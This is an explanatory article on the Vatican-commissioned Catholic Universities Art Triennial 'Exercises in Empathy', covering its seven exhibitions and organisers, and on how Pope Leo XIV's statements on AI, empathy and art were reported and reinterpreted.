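# The Vatican's Catholic Universities Art Triennial and the case for human art over AI

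## What is the Catholic Universities Art Triennial?

The Catholic Universities Art Triennial, or ArtCut, is a series of contemporary art exhibitions at seven Catholic universities in the Americas, Europe and Africa. The Vatican's culture office commissioned it. The first edition, "Exercises in Empathy", opened in Rio de Janeiro on 27 August 2026 and should end with a final exhibition in Venice. Its organisers tie it to Pope Leo XIV's teaching on artificial intelligence, particularly his claim that AI systems can simulate empathy but do not understand what they produce.

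The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church, headed by the Pope, and a dicastery is one of its departments. The Dicastery for Culture and Education deals with schools, universities and the arts. Its duties include the Holy See's pavilions at the Venice Biennale, a large international art show, according to Exaudi's *Dicastery for Culture and Education*. Pope Leo signed his first encyclical, a formal teaching letter from a pope, on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published it ten days later. The encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. A triennial (in Italian, *triennale*) is a show held every three years, so the name implies a second edition around 2029, though the organisers' announcement of August 2026 gives no date for one.

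### Who runs it

As commissioner, the Dicastery ordered the exhibitions and is responsible for them. Its prefect, or head, is Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça, who used to run the Vatican library. Pope Francis put him in charge of culture and education in September 2022. The triennial was his idea, according to Spreaker's *Arte tra empatia e macchine, la sfida dell'Università Cattolica*, the page for an Italian radio programme about the Milan show.

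The chief curator is Nuno Crespo, an art critic who directs the School of Arts at the Universidade Católica Portuguesa. He holds a doctorate in philosophy and has written on Kant, Wittgenstein and Walter Benjamin, according to his biography in the Holy See Press Office's *ARTCUT/ Catholic Universities Triennal*. An assistant curator, João Pedro Amorim, and fourteen local curators across the seven cities work under him. One of the local curators, Kiluanji Kia Henda in Luanda, is also an exhibiting artist.

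Each university has considerable freedom within the common theme. Boston College's *Empathy and accompaniment* gives the fullest account of how a host came to take part. The cardinal sent an invitation to James Keenan, a Jesuit theologian and the college's vice provost for global engagement. The college then chose "Accompaniment" as its angle because it wanted something distinctively Jesuit. Three of the seven hosts are Jesuit universities. Milan called its exhibition "Spiritual Machines".

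### Dates, places and numbers

The dates below come from the Holy See Press Office's August schedule, except the closing dates for Boston and Milan, which come from later, more local sources that give different days. The last column shows the number of entries on the official list of artists.

| City and university | Local curators | Opening, 2026 | Closing, 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
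| Rio de Janeiro, Pontifícia Universidade Católica do Rio de Janeiro | Luiz Camillo Osorio, Cadu | 27 August | 15 November | 7 |
| Santiago, Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile | Alexia Tala | 3 September | 22 November | 20 |
| Bogotá, Pontificia Universidad Javeriana | Lucía Parias, Sylvia Suárez | 9 September | November (no day given) | 13 |
| Boston, Boston College | Sheila Gallagher | 23 September | 15 November | 9 |
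| Milan, Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore | Elena di Raddo, Alessandra Squizzato | 6 October | 20 November | 4 |
| Lisbon, Universidade Católica Portuguesa | Filipa Oliveira, João Sarmento | 12 October | 15 December | 30 |
| Luanda, Universidade Católica de Angola | Kiluanji Kia Henda, Mehak Vieira, Osvaldo Sebastião da Silva, Suzana Sousa | 29 October | 20 December | 21 |

The August schedule gives only "until December" as the closing date for both Boston and Milan. Boston College gives 15 November in *Exercises in Empathy* and elsewhere, and Centore repeated that date in *Catholic Universities Art Triennial exhibit brings imaginative empathy to Boston* in late October, while the show was running. For Milan, il Giornale's *In Cattolica l’empatia che accende le macchine* (2026) and the radio programme both give 20 November. The table uses the November dates because a host university is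 more likely to know when its exhibition closes than a press office writing weeks before the opening.

Other figures also vary between sources, mostly because people count differently. Boston College's *Art Cut* gives Crespo's own tally of 104 artists, 14 curators, 8 cities and 3 continents. Seven cities have a university exhibition, and the eighth is almost certainly Venice. Three continents is correct if the Americas count as one. The Spanish version of the announcement, the Holy See Press Office's *ARTCUT / Trienal de las Universidades Católicas*, lists four continents, seven cities and fifteen curators, which is correct if North and South America count separately and Crespo is counted with the fourteen local curators.

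The figure of 104 artists matches the number of entries on the official list, but two entries are repeats. Deborah Stratman is listed in both Santiago and Luanda, and the duo Bárbara Wagner and Benjamin de Burca in both Boston and Luanda. That leaves 102 different names, though the number of individual people is higher because several entries are pairs or collectives. Boston College advertises ten artists where the list has nine entries, apparently because it counts the duo as two people. The cardinal's figure of "about a hundred" is the safest one to repeat.

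The date of the Venice exhibition is less clear. The official programme runs through 2026–2027, "culminating in Venice", and Smithsonian magazine's *Following Pope Leo XIV’s Encyclical, the Vatican Announces a New Art Triennial* puts the finale in 2027. Boston College, however, expects the Venice exhibition, a selection by Crespo from all seven venues, in 2028. Catholic Culture's *Vatican announces series of contemporary art exhibitions at universities* gives February 2028 as the end of the whole triennial. A show running from late 2027 into 2028 would fit most of these dates, but that is a guess. The official plan is still 2027, with no month or venue given.

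### How AI came into it

Press coverage has mostly treated ArtCut as the Vatican's answer to AI. The project is older than that description.

The Dicastery presented the triennial in Rome on 30 October 2025, six and a half months before Leo signed the encyclical, at a congress for the sixtieth anniversary of *Gravissimum Educationis*, the Second Vatican Council's declaration on education. It already had the name "Art Cut" and a chief curator, whose appointment Universidade Católica Portuguesa's *Nuno Crespo appointed Chief Curator of the first Art Triennale* (2025) reported the same day. Crespo described the triennial then as "an extensive conversation" across many countries, in which art, education and culture would show their part in developing "intelligent, humane, and empathetic societies". Artists would reflect on "contemporary issues", which the announcement did not specify. It does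 not mention AI, though it lists digital platforms among the places where the triennial would happen.

The next public mention dates from 7 May 2026, eight days before the signing. Cristiano Grisogoni, of the Dicastery's contemporary art office, told the Art Newspaper about a new triennial of works by artists and students at seven Catholic universities, with a presentation in Venice "early next year". *Sound-based Holy See pavilion opens at Venice Biennale* (Harris, 2026), an article on other Vatican art projects, reported these plans in a few lines at the end, again without mentioning AI.

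The encyclical came next, followed by the official launch, which the Holy See Press Office (2026) lists under 7 August. Tolentino wrote an essay for the occasion, *L’empatia è una risorsa che le università cattoliche portano in sé* ("Empathy is a resource that Catholic universities carry within them"), which the Press Office published. He argues that AI promises to simulate our humanity, which technology can never replace, and that Leo therefore treats empathy as something in danger. He writes that the triennial arose from this appeal.

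That cannot be right as a history of the project. By the time Leo signed the encyclical, ArtCut had a name, a chief curator, seven universities and a plan for Venice, and it had been public for half a year. The encyclical probably supplied an argument. Crespo's description included empathy from the start, but only as one adjective among three. Leo's claim that machines can only simulate empathy gave the organisers a much stronger reason to put it at the centre. Tolentino may, however, have meant the theme of the first edition and not the institution. The title "Exercises in Empathy" is absent from both earlier reports, so somebody could have chosen it with the encyclical in mind. Smithsonian magazine calls the title a direct reference to the encyclical, and that may be so.

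Much of the coverage of the launch relies on one phrase. After quoting Leo on AI, the English announcement describes the triennial's purpose as deepening the public debate on "safeguarding what is fundamentally human". The Italian version, the Holy See Press Office's *ARTCUT/ Triennale delle Università Cattoliche*, has only *salvaguardia dell'umano*, the safeguarding of the human, and the Spanish also omits "fundamentally". In all three versions the phrase refers to what needs protecting, and none of them ranks human art above machine art or bars artists from using AI.

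That contrast came from journalists, with some help from the organisers. *Vatican Exhibition Series Centers "Fundamentally Human" Art Over AI* (Nayyar, 2026) took a phrase about humanity and applied it to the art. Diario de Cultura's *El papa León XIV impulsa una trienal artística* (2026) presented the triennial as the Pope's own initiative in defence of human creativity. Crespo spoke in a radio interview of exercising our humanity under a "dictatorship of the algorithm", a line that Observador's *Nuno Crespo* (2026) used as its headline. Catholic Culture's short August notice of the launch covers empathy, aesthetics and ethics but never mentions AI.

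### What else it is for, and who pays

Most of the stated aims have little to do with technology. The announcement promises new commissions, publications and public programmes alongside the exhibitions, and raises the question of what higher education is for. Tolentino wants to build a working network among Catholic universities, which are far apart and do not always act on their shared identity. He also hopes the triennial will draw specialists out of their own fields, and cites John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century cardinal who wrote *The Idea of a University*, on scholars who begin as rivals and learn to consult one another. In the Spanish text, the Dicastery adds that the project brings together its two areas of responsibility, culture and education.

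The programme uses "empathy" in a fairly exact sense, which Tolentino's essay takes from Edith Stein, the philosopher and saint who wrote her doctoral dissertation on the subject. The German philosopher Theodor Lipps had earlier explained our understanding of other people as projection, in which I see a face and read my own feelings into it. If so, I never get beyond myself. Stein answered that we grasp another person's pain as theirs, without ever living it as they do. Tolentino thinks a work of art trains this capacity, since it is a physical object that also carries somebody's intention or wound, and looking at it properly means holding back judgement for a while. This is the idea behind the "School of Empathy" in Crespo's curatorial statement, which also calls the triennial a "moral laboratory".

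The hosts have used this for their own purposes. Keenan explains the Boston theme in terms of a world of conflict, in which people should first respond to a stranger with something other than scorn or suspicion. The college's public programme included a lecture, a communal meal for people involved in prison ministry and a sung remembrance for All Souls' Day. Anyone who came across ArtCut only there could easily have missed its connection to AI.

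The triennial's funding sources are unclear. The August announcement contains no budget or list of sponsors. Two administrative offices at Boston College organised the exhibition there, which suggests that the host universities pay at least part of the local costs. In Lisbon, Universidade Católica Portuguesa has used the triennial in fundraising. Its donor page, *The Art of Shaping the Future*, presents the show as the sort of project that depends on a community's contributions, but gives no amounts.

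According to the dates in the table, five of the seven exhibitions should have closed by 5 December 2026. Lisbon's, the largest, runs for another ten days. It occupies the university, the Museu do Chiado and the Brotéria cultural centre, according to RTP's *Vaticano apresenta Trienal em Lisboa para relançar a empatia através da arte* (2026), published on the day it opened. By then the five earlier shows had also opened. Luanda's should stay open until 20 December, though the only evidence that it opened on time is the August schedule.

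## What is on show in the seven cities?

The seven exhibitions include photographs, films, weaving, sculpture and installations. Some works in Boston are about people in trouble, such as migrants, prisoners and the bereaved, while others are baskets or abstract pieces made from old cloth. Only Milan's exhibition has a title that refers to machines, and none of the published descriptions mentions a work that uses AI or is about it.

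The Dicastery planned one general announcement and left later publicity to the universities, working with its staff, according to the Holy See Press Office's Spanish version of the announcement. The announcement lists the artists in each city but not their works or any local themes. Boston College described every artist's contribution, so its exhibition is the easiest to picture. For the other cities, the names give some idea of the curators' interests, since many of the artists are well known, but the works on show may have differed from their earlier ones.

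### Rio de Janeiro, Santiago and Bogotá

The best-known name in Rio is Anna Maria Maiolino, an Italian-born Brazilian artist in her eighties whom Smithsonian magazine presents as the headliner. For her most familiar installations, she rolls hundreds of clay balls and coils by hand, no two quite alike, and leaves them unfired so that they dry and crack during the exhibition. Brígida Baltar, who died in 2022, collected mist in glass containers. Antonio Manuel submitted his naked body to a Rio art salon in 1970, under the military dictatorship, and stripped at the opening after the jury rejected him. All three used their hands or bodies as material, which may be why the curators put them together. The list also includes the American artist Arthur Jafa, whose *Love Is the Message, The Message Is Death* (2016) is a seven-minute film of found footage of Black American life.

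Santiago's list is much longer and leans towards land, plants and Indigenous history. Bernardo Oyarzún filled Chile's pavilion at the 2017 Venice Biennale with more than a thousand masks made by craftspeople from the Mapuche, the country's largest Indigenous people. The British artist Hamish Fulton goes on long walks and exhibits only the photographs and short texts that result. Josefina Guilisasti, who is from Santiago, describes her work, much of it handcraft, as "historical rescue", according to Smithsonian magazine. It deals with heritage, accumulation and what a society chooses to forget. The magazine also highlights the Thai video artist Korakrit Arunanondchai, whose installations, according to a Stockholm museum it cites, are about identities that fall between generations, genders and nationalities.

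Rivane Neuenschwander, one of the artists in Santiago, often works directly with visitors. For *I Wish Your Wish* (2003), she printed strangers' wishes on coloured ribbons and hung them on a wall. Visitors could take a ribbon, tie it round their wrist and leave a new wish on paper in its place. The piece would suit a triennial of "exercises" very well, though it is unclear from the list whether she showed it or another work.

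Several of the artists in Bogotá have made listening part of their work. Apichatpong Weerasethakul, a Thai film director, shot *Memoria* (2021) in Colombia. The film is about a woman who hears a loud bang that nobody else can hear. Leonel Vásquez builds sound installations with river stones and water. Alejandro Castillejo, an anthropologist, served on Colombia's truth commission and was responsible for its volume of testimonies from the armed conflict. Claudia Andujar has photographed the Yanomami people of the Amazon since the 1970s and campaigned for their land. Listening to people who have suffered would be an obvious way to approach empathy in Colombia, but this is an inference from the list of artists, not the curators' explanation.

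### Boston: "Accompaniment"

The Boston exhibition was in a room with stained-glass windows in the Burns Library. Its curator, Sheila Gallagher, is an artist who works on belief and grief. According to Boston College, she sees accompaniment as a way of closing the distance between people, and describes the artist's labour as a form of "keeping company". She wanted visitors to go beyond an intellectual response and feel close to the people in the works.

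Lisa Elmaleh's photographs fit this idea most directly. She travelled along the US-Mexico border, volunteering with aid organisations while she photographed asylum seekers and the people who gave them food, shelter and medical care. Boston showed nine works from the series, *Promised Land/Tierra Prometida*. One is a black-and-white print, 24 by 20 inches, of four nuns in Nogales, on the Mexican side. Elmaleh uses a bulky large-format camera that takes time to set up, so her sitters have to agree to stay still. The college presents the series as a challenge to the usual news images of immigration.

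Sidival Fila is a Brazilian-born Franciscan friar who lives in a convent on the Palatine Hill in Rome. He stitches, folds or stretches old and discarded cloth, including linen, silk and brocade, into abstract pieces. Artdaily's *Boston College selected to present "Exercises in Empathy" global exhibition* (2026) lists seven new works by him in Boston, two of them painting-like and five of them sculptures. According to Boston College, one sculpture from 2026 is made of wooden beams with textiles glued to them and hand-painted thread, and is a little over two metres tall and 12 centimetres wide. The college says he redeems an object from being a mere "thing" and lets it tell its own story.

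Jeremy Frey, a Passamaquoddy basket maker from Maine, contributed baskets, a flat woven piece and a video called *Ash*, named after the tree whose wood he weaves. He harvests the material himself and uses techniques his people have handed down over generations. His basket *Absence* (2025), made of ash and sweetgrass, is about 20 inches high. Sonia Gomes, from São Paulo, twists, knots and bundles worn clothes and other used textiles into hanging or wiry forms. Artdaily lists eleven of her fabric works, some of them new, and she remade one installation for the room.

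The rest of the show was mainly film and video. The most demanding piece was *Final Meals* by Lucky Pierre, a Chicago group. Begun in 2002 or 2003 (Boston College gives both years), it reconstructs the last meals that prisoners requested before Texas executed them. Volunteers cook the food and eat it on camera. Boston showed an eight-hour loop of the 122-hour video. Corita Kent, a nun and pop artist who died in 1986, was represented by Baylis Glascock's twelve-minute film of the 1964 Mary's Day procession at her Los Angeles college.

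Deb Todd Wheeler showed a book about some 300 "grief walks" she had arranged, each for one mourner, with music and other sounds tied to places along the route. Readers could scan a code in the book to hear the audio. Bárbara Wagner and Benjamin de Burca's *RISE* (2018) combines documentary with musical performance to look at migration and how people present themselves. Manthia Diawara's 2009 documentary follows the Martinican philosopher Édouard Glissant across the Atlantic as he discusses his ideas about how cultures mix.

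Michael Centore reviewed the show for the National Catholic Reporter in late October, under a headline about its "imaginative empathy". He found a "subtle ecological message" in a Fila piece from a series called *Sindoni*, Italian for "shrouds", which he connected with the spirit of the Franciscans. The review is favourable, but the newspaper is Catholic and its readers are probably sympathetic to the project. The college's exhibition pages give no attendance figures.

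### Milan: "Spiritual Machines"

Milan had the fewest artists, with four: Gian Maria Tosatti from Italy, Orla Barry from Ireland, Rodrigo Cass from Brazil and Rui Chafes from Portugal. The university placed their works in its courtyards, classrooms and other indoor spaces, according to Zazoom's *Art Cut ’26 trova spazio alla Cattolica di Milano* (2026). At the opening, the rector, Elena Beccalli, said that beauty educates the way we look at things. Zazoom's *Art Cut alla Cattolica di Milano la mostra Esercizi di empatia* (2026), citing a Vatican News report, says that Tolentino invited visitors to find out whether art could give them back some inner space.

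The work that drew the most attention is *Respiro* ("Breath"). il Giornale describes a dimly lit upper corridor, overlooking a courtyard by the Renaissance architect Bramante, where liquid drips from a grate in the ceiling and forms what looks like a bloodstain on the floor. The corridor stayed open, so students and lecturers walked past the stain on their way to class. The article quotes a description of the piece as crossing the building "under the skin".

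Il Giornale does not name the maker of *Respiro*. Tosatti seems the most likely of the four, though this is a guess from his earlier work. He usually alters whole buildings, and in 2022 he turned the Italian pavilion in Venice into an abandoned factory. Chafes is known mainly for black steel sculpture, and Barry for performance and writing that draw on her other job as a sheep farmer. Cass had just had his first solo exhibition in Portugal, which Crespo co-curated, and the title of Universidade Católica Portuguesa's *Rodrigo Cass · Geometria Sensível* (2026) ("sensitive geometry") suggests quite different interests.

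The subtitle is also open to interpretation. Il Giornale links the exhibition to the encyclical's passage on AI systems that simulate empathy, which would make "spiritual machines" an ironic phrase for something that cannot exist. The phrase also happens to echo *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a 1999 book in which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that computers would claim to have spiritual experiences.

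Crespo's curatorial statement, in the version Boston College published, offers another explanation. It calls works of art "empathic devices that need to be activated". On that reading, the spiritual machines are the artworks, and the visitor's attention activates them. This fits the exhibition better. *Respiro* is literally a device, with a mechanism hidden in the ceiling, but nothing in il Giornale's description involves computers. Zazoom's *Arte tecnologia e sacro in mostra* (2026), published the day after the opening, may be about the same show. It describes fourteen works that combine art and technology to express a modern desire for transcendence, but it doesn't mention AI.

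### Lisbon and Luanda

Photographs published by Nayyar show part of the largest exhibition, in Lisbon. In one, Carlos Bunga's *Nómada. Aprendendo a fazer o pino* ("Nomad. Learning to do a handstand", 2025) is at the front of a room at the university, with Andreia Santana's *Walk Through Frame* (2024) behind it and Julião Sarmento's *Perfect Home* (2019) in the background. Bunga made his name with large, temporary structures of cardboard, tape and house paint that look like rooms or shelters. Sarmento, who died in 2021, was one of Portugal's best-known painters. Another image shows *Coração* ("Heart", 2013) by Vanderlei Lopes, a Brazilian sculptor who works largely in bronze.

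A nomad, a frame to walk through and a perfect home all suggest houses, as does the rest of the Lisbon list. Gordon Matta-Clark sawed a New Jersey house in two in 1974. Heidi Bucher pressed latex-soaked gauze against the walls of rooms and peeled it off in one piece. Martha Rosler pasted pictures of the Vietnam War into photographs of American living rooms. Mona Hatoum enlarges kitchen utensils until they become threatening. Taysir Batniji had a journalist in Gaza photograph houses that Israeli attacks had destroyed, and presented the pictures like estate agents' advertisements. The list also includes a firm of architects, Aires Mateus. Lisbon's theme was therefore very probably the home, including what it means to lose one. This would be a good subject for an exhibition on empathy, since almost everyone can imagine being without a home.

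The Luanda list includes many Angolan artists, several of whom have made work about the aftermath of colonial rule and war. Kiluanji Kia Henda's *Icarus 13* (2008) is a set of photographs documenting an invented Angolan mission to the Sun, in which the mausoleum of the country's first president appears as the spaceship. Edson Chagas moves discarded objects around city streets and photographs them where they seem to belong. Sammy Baloji, from the Democratic Republic of Congo, has combined colonial-era photographs of Congolese workers with his own pictures of derelict mines. The choice of artists suggests an exhibition about history and the city, though here too the evidence is their earlier work.

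### How much of the art is about AI?

The published descriptions include no work in which an artist uses, depicts or criticises AI, although the Italian weekly Famiglia Cristiana reported in *La rivoluzione dell'empatia all'Università Cattolica* (2026) that 104 artists were reflecting on "art, empathy and AI". The descriptions do support the other two themes, art and empathy.

The evidence is strongest for Boston, because the college described all nine entries. The most advanced technology in those descriptions is the location-based audio and scannable code in Wheeler's sound walks. The choice of Diawara's film is stronger evidence. Boston showed his film about Glissant, although he has also made one about AI, *AI: African Intelligence* (2022), which sets the technology beside spirit-possession rituals in Senegalese fishing communities. A curator who wanted the exhibition to be about AI would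 surely have chosen the AI film.

Several other works predate 2022, when AI image generators reached the general public. They include Kent's procession, Diawara's documentary, *RISE*, and *Coração* and *Perfect Home* in Lisbon. *Final Meals* was also started before then. Several artists on the Lisbon list died long before 2022: Bucher in 1993, the photographer Francesca Woodman in 1981, Matta-Clark in 1978 and the painter Amadeo de Souza-Cardoso in 1918.

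The five other exhibitions could still contain exceptions. Patricia Domínguez, in Santiago, has long combined medicinal plants and healing rituals with digital devices, and a new work by her could easily touch on AI. An artist might also have used an AI tool to edit a video or clean up sound without mentioning it. The organisers' announcement does not prohibit this or require artists to declare how they made their work. The triennial may therefore include some use of AI, even though AI does not seem to be the subject the artists were given.

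Crespo also curated a separate project in which five Portuguese artists made new works about AI and the automation of culture, according to IN&OUT of the BOX's *Artistic Research*. But his choices for the triennial look more like the result of long-standing interests. He had already published studies of Sarmento, Chafes, Aires Mateus, the photographer Daniel Blaufuks and the film director Pedro Costa, as his biography from the Holy See Press Office shows, and all five are on the triennial's list of artists. Every city except Boston also has at least one Portuguese artist or group. Curators normally return to artists they know, so this isn't improper, but it does suggest that the selection didn't start from AI.

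Crespo's public statements point to a different worry, that people have stopped talking to one another. Algorithms are at most one of the causes. In a statement printed by Smithsonian magazine, he calls art an essential way of speaking in a time of "radical dissent" and "impossible conversations". He also told Observador that artists can shed light on difficult conversations. Tolentino is more concerned with technology. In a prepared statement, also published by Smithsonian, he said that people are delegating even emotional processes to algorithms, and that insisting on human empathy is therefore an act of hope.

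The cardinal's argument does not depend on art about AI. If the worry is that people will rely on machines to understand one another, an exhibition can respond by giving visitors practice in doing it themselves. Elmaleh's nuns or a stranger eating a condemned man's last meal would do this better than a picture of a robot. The exhibitions are less useful as evidence for the headline claim that human art has something machine art lacks. Testing that would require showing visitors both kinds, preferably without telling them which was which, and the organisers announced no such comparison in any of the seven cities.

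## What has Pope Leo said about AI and art?

Pope Leo has said that relying on AI can weaken people's creativity and that AI threatens the creative industries. In October 2026, he said that art and machine output are different kinds of thing. He has not banned AI or told artists to avoid it. One press account of his teaching, that AI lacks the perspective "necessary to create art", mixes his words with a news site's. The encyclical passage is about understanding and wisdom, and doesn't mention art.

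### Before the encyclical

Much of Leo's thinking on AI follows *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on artificial and human intelligence. The Vatican's doctrinal office and its Dicastery for Culture and Education issued the note in the last months of Pope Francis's papacy.

The two departments acknowledged that AI can learn from the results of human creativity and generate new "artifacts", often with a speed and skill that match or exceed those of people. It can produce text and images "indistinguishable from human compositions". But they objected to judging intelligence by such results alone. The Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's, leaves out emotion, creativity and the sense of beauty. They argued that human intelligence also grows through a body and a personal history, so a person can learn from an illness, a reconciliation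 or a sunset, while a machine has only data. They therefore called generative AI "a tool, not a person", and said it can simulate an empathetic response but cannot feel empathy.

After conceding this much, the Church could hardly argue that machine-made pictures always look worse. Any difference had to lie in their origin.

Leo became pope in May 2025. That November, in *Audience with representatives of the world of Cinema* (Leo XIV, 2025), he told film-makers that algorithms tend to repeat what "works", whereas "art opens up what is possible". He did not mention AI in the address. He had been talking about cinemas closing and screens that are always on, and he went on to ask his audience to defend slowness, silence and difference. He was probably thinking of the algorithms that streaming services use to recommend films, which favour whatever has already succeeded. He was not objecting to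 technology in film-making, since he included special effects technicians in a long list of people a film depends on.

The speech was well received. The actor Cate Blanchett, who was there, said that Leo "really spoke to our common humanity", according to the National Catholic Reporter. But some listeners read more into the speech than Leo had said. Haddon, in *The Pope Just Called for a Rebellion of the Real*, took it as a stand against AI and the technology companies, and named Elon Musk and Sam Altman as the culprits.

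Two months later, Leo XIV (2026) addressed AI and creative work directly in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message for World Communications Day, the Church's annual day devoted to the media. He wrote that AI systems had increasingly taken control of producing texts, music and videos. As a result, he warned, much of the creative industry could disappear, and people would become passive consumers of "unthought thoughts", presumably words and images that nobody ever had in mind. He also wrote that the masterpieces of music, art and literature were becoming "mere training grounds for machines". He wanted clear labels on AI content and protection for creators' authorship and ownership of their work.

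Leo's central argument in the message, however, is that the real question is what human beings can achieve, not what machines can do. He compared surrendering one's imagination to a machine with burying one's talents, an allusion to the parable in which a servant hides his master's money in the ground instead of putting it to use. If that is the worry, even excellent AI images would be a problem, because somebody would have stopped learning to make images. The argument applies much less to an artist who uses AI and still does the hard thinking. In the same message, Leo called for the "wise use" of powerful tools and said the task was to guide digital innovation, not to stop it.

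The message also drew attention outside the Church. PC Gamer's *Pope Leo XIV brings not peace but a sword to AI oligarchs* proposed giving him a column and interpreted his complaint as being that AI games and films leave the audience with no other human mind to engage with. Leo had made that point mainly about chatbots that imitate friendship, but applying it to games and films is a fair extension of what he wrote about "anonymous products".

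On 22 May 2026, shortly before the encyclical came out, Pope Leo spoke to a conference on the same theme. In *Audience with participants in the International Conference "Preserving Human Voices and Faces"* (Leo XIV, 2026), he attacked chatbots that exploit people's need for relationships. He ended by hoping for "a restored trust in technology" as a fruit of human genius.

### AI and art in *Magnifica Humanitas*

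The encyclical's main discussion of AI is in paragraphs 97 to 111. The passage about the "spark" in art comes in paragraph 122, in a discussion of human weakness and suffering.

Leo begins his discussion of AI in paragraph 98 by warning that anything one says about it may soon be out of date, and that even its designers have a limited understanding of how it works. He writes that developers "cultivate" these systems more than they build them, by creating a framework within which the intelligence grows, and that what happens inside remains largely unknown.

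Leo is much more definite in paragraph 99, where he says that AI systems imitate some functions of human intelligence, often faster than people can. But they have no body, undergo no experiences, feel no joy or pain, and do not know "from within" what love, work or friendship means. He says they have no conscience, because they do not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences. They can simulate empathy, but they "do not understand what they produce", since they lack the "affective, relational and spiritual perspective" through which people grow in wisdom. A person learns through choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity, while a machine adapts statistically to data and feedback, which Leo accepts can be very effective.

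These two paragraphs are hard to reconcile. If nobody understands the computations inside an AI system, it is unclear how Leo can be sure they involve no experience. He could answer that experience requires a living body and a soul, which software would lack no matter what we discovered about it. A Catholic could consistently hold that view, but Leo does not state it in paragraph 99.

In paragraph 100, Leo calls AI "a valuable tool" that needs vigilance, and describes three risks in personal use. Results come so easily that people may settle for ready-made answers, which can weaken "personal creativity and judgment". The answers seem objective but reflect the assumptions of the people who designed and trained the system. Simulated friendship or care, which he admits is sometimes helpful, can gradually reduce a lonely person's desire for human company until it is gone. Leo is concerned here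 with the user's creativity, and gives no opinion on whether AI itself is creative.

In paragraph 111 of the encyclical, Leo appeals to developers. He writes that technological innovation can, in one sense, be a way of taking part in God's act of creation. Artists and writers have to consider the values their work conveys, and he says developers should take the same care with theirs. This comparison makes it hard to read the encyclical as an attack on AI in the name of art.

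In paragraph 121, Leo writes that even when people commit terrible acts, "a small light" keeps shining within humanity. He quotes Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived the Nazi camps, who wrote that man invented the gas chambers of Auschwitz but also walked into them upright with a prayer on his lips. In paragraph 122, Leo argues that experiencing our own limits allows us to recognise every person's dignity. He says we can still sense a fraternity larger than ourselves and still find injustice scandalous. He then writes that authentic culture and art "preserve this spark, resisting the normalization of evil".

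His examples are Beethoven's Ninth Symphony as a desire for unity, Picasso's *Guernica* as a denunciation of dehumanisation, and the film *Schindler's List* as a call to remember. He then turns to the Red Cross, the abolition of slavery, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the nurses and parents who quietly look after others. The spark is therefore humanity's surviving sense of dignity and fraternity, and art is one of several things that keep it alive.

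Paragraph 122 contrasts art that resists evil with a culture that has got used to it, and does not mention machines. Plenty of human art would not resist evil. For example, a gifted painter's propaganda for a death camp would be entirely human but would preserve nothing of what Leo has in mind.

### The October address

On 2 October 2026, Leo received about thirty artists and curators at the Vatican, according to Giuliano's *Does the Church Need Artists?*, a November 2026 essay for the art platform e-flux. They had worked on the Holy See's pavilions in Venice or on other projects of the Dicastery. Leo thanked them for this work in *Audience with artists and curators of the Meeting "The Art of Possibility"* (Leo XIV, 2026). He did not name the triennial, although four of its exhibitions had already opened.

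Leo first argued in the speech that search engines encourage sameness. They provide thousands of instant answers, he said, but they only return what already exists and tend to give us what we already want. In an age of technology and consumerism, he saw homogenisation and noise as dangers alongside censorship and enforced silence. He called art "a different kind of 'search engine'", which works by inquiry instead of indexing and keeps searching for what connects the facts.

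This develops what he told the film-makers about algorithms repeating what works. He makes a similar point in paragraph 128 of the encyclical, that technology which only classifies and optimises what exists can get in the way of growth. The Italian text, *Artisti partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dal Dicastero per la Cultura e l'Educazione* (Leo XIV, 2026), is closer than the English to the earlier speech. It uses *appiattimento*, or flattening, for homogenisation, and praises art that "slows" the gaze, where the English has "draws". At this point, Leo was talking about search and consumption and had not yet mentioned AI. Whether AI makes art more alike is a separate question, which researchers can test.

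He came to AI near the end, when he said that it had become urgent to distinguish human art from what machines produce:

> "There is an ontological difference — even before an aesthetic one"

Leo's distinction is between art and what a machine can generate by statistical calculation from millions of images that other people created. The difference is ontological, meaning it lies in what a thing is, rather than aesthetic, which would mean it lies in how the thing looks or how good it is. A forged banknote may be a perfect copy, but it is still not money, because of where it came from. Similarly, an AI image could be beautiful and fool every visitor to a gallery without affecting Leo's claim. This is consistent with what the Vatican conceded in 2025 about indistinguishable images. It also means that no experiment in which people look at pictures could confirm or refute his claim.

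Leo defined what machines make by the process that produces it, but he did not define art. His only argument for the difference came in the next sentence, where he said that algorithms lack "the spark of the human" and quoted paragraph 122. He was giving a short speech of thanks, so a full argument would have been out of place.

### How the "spark" moved

Between May and October, Leo's sentence about art and evil was recast as one about art and AI. The shift began the day after the encyclical came out, when *A modern Tower of Babel?* (Harris, 2026) reported Leo's warning about AI under a subheading that presented *Guernica* as "a human creation" of almost prophetic significance. Leo had used the phrase about prophecy, but he had not stressed that the painting was made by a human.

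Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit and the undersecretary of the Dicastery for Culture and Education, made the encyclical's connection to art explicit in the July/August issue of Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine. He acknowledged that the encyclical is "not a treatise on aesthetics", but he found a theory of art in it by reading paragraphs 99 and 122 together. On his account, Leo asks what art preserves that a machine can never possess. Spadaro's answer is that a work of art contains somebody's biography, desire and wounds, and "a machine has no wounds". Art can be prophetic, in his view, only because its maker has a vulnerable body and a history. He thought this difference would remain even if a machine one day wrote a faultless, even moving, screenplay and won an Oscar for it, which he considered possible.

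This is very close to what Leo said in October, at a meeting that Spadaro's department organised. Popes usually have help with such speeches, so the interpretation may have come from the Dicastery, but that is speculation.

In the Italian text, Leo says that algorithms lack the spark of the human, then quotes paragraph 122 of the encyclical in a separate sentence. The English version joins the two sentences with "whereas", which makes the encyclical seem to contrast art with algorithms. Lee (2026), in *Pope Leo Calls to Save Art From AI*, put the joined sentence directly under her headline. She also wrote of censorship and homogenisation "under AI", where Leo had blamed technology and consumerism. By November, Giuliano had summarised the speech as saying that AI lacks the "human spark" that authentic art can safeguard, without indicating that the two halves of that claim had different origins.

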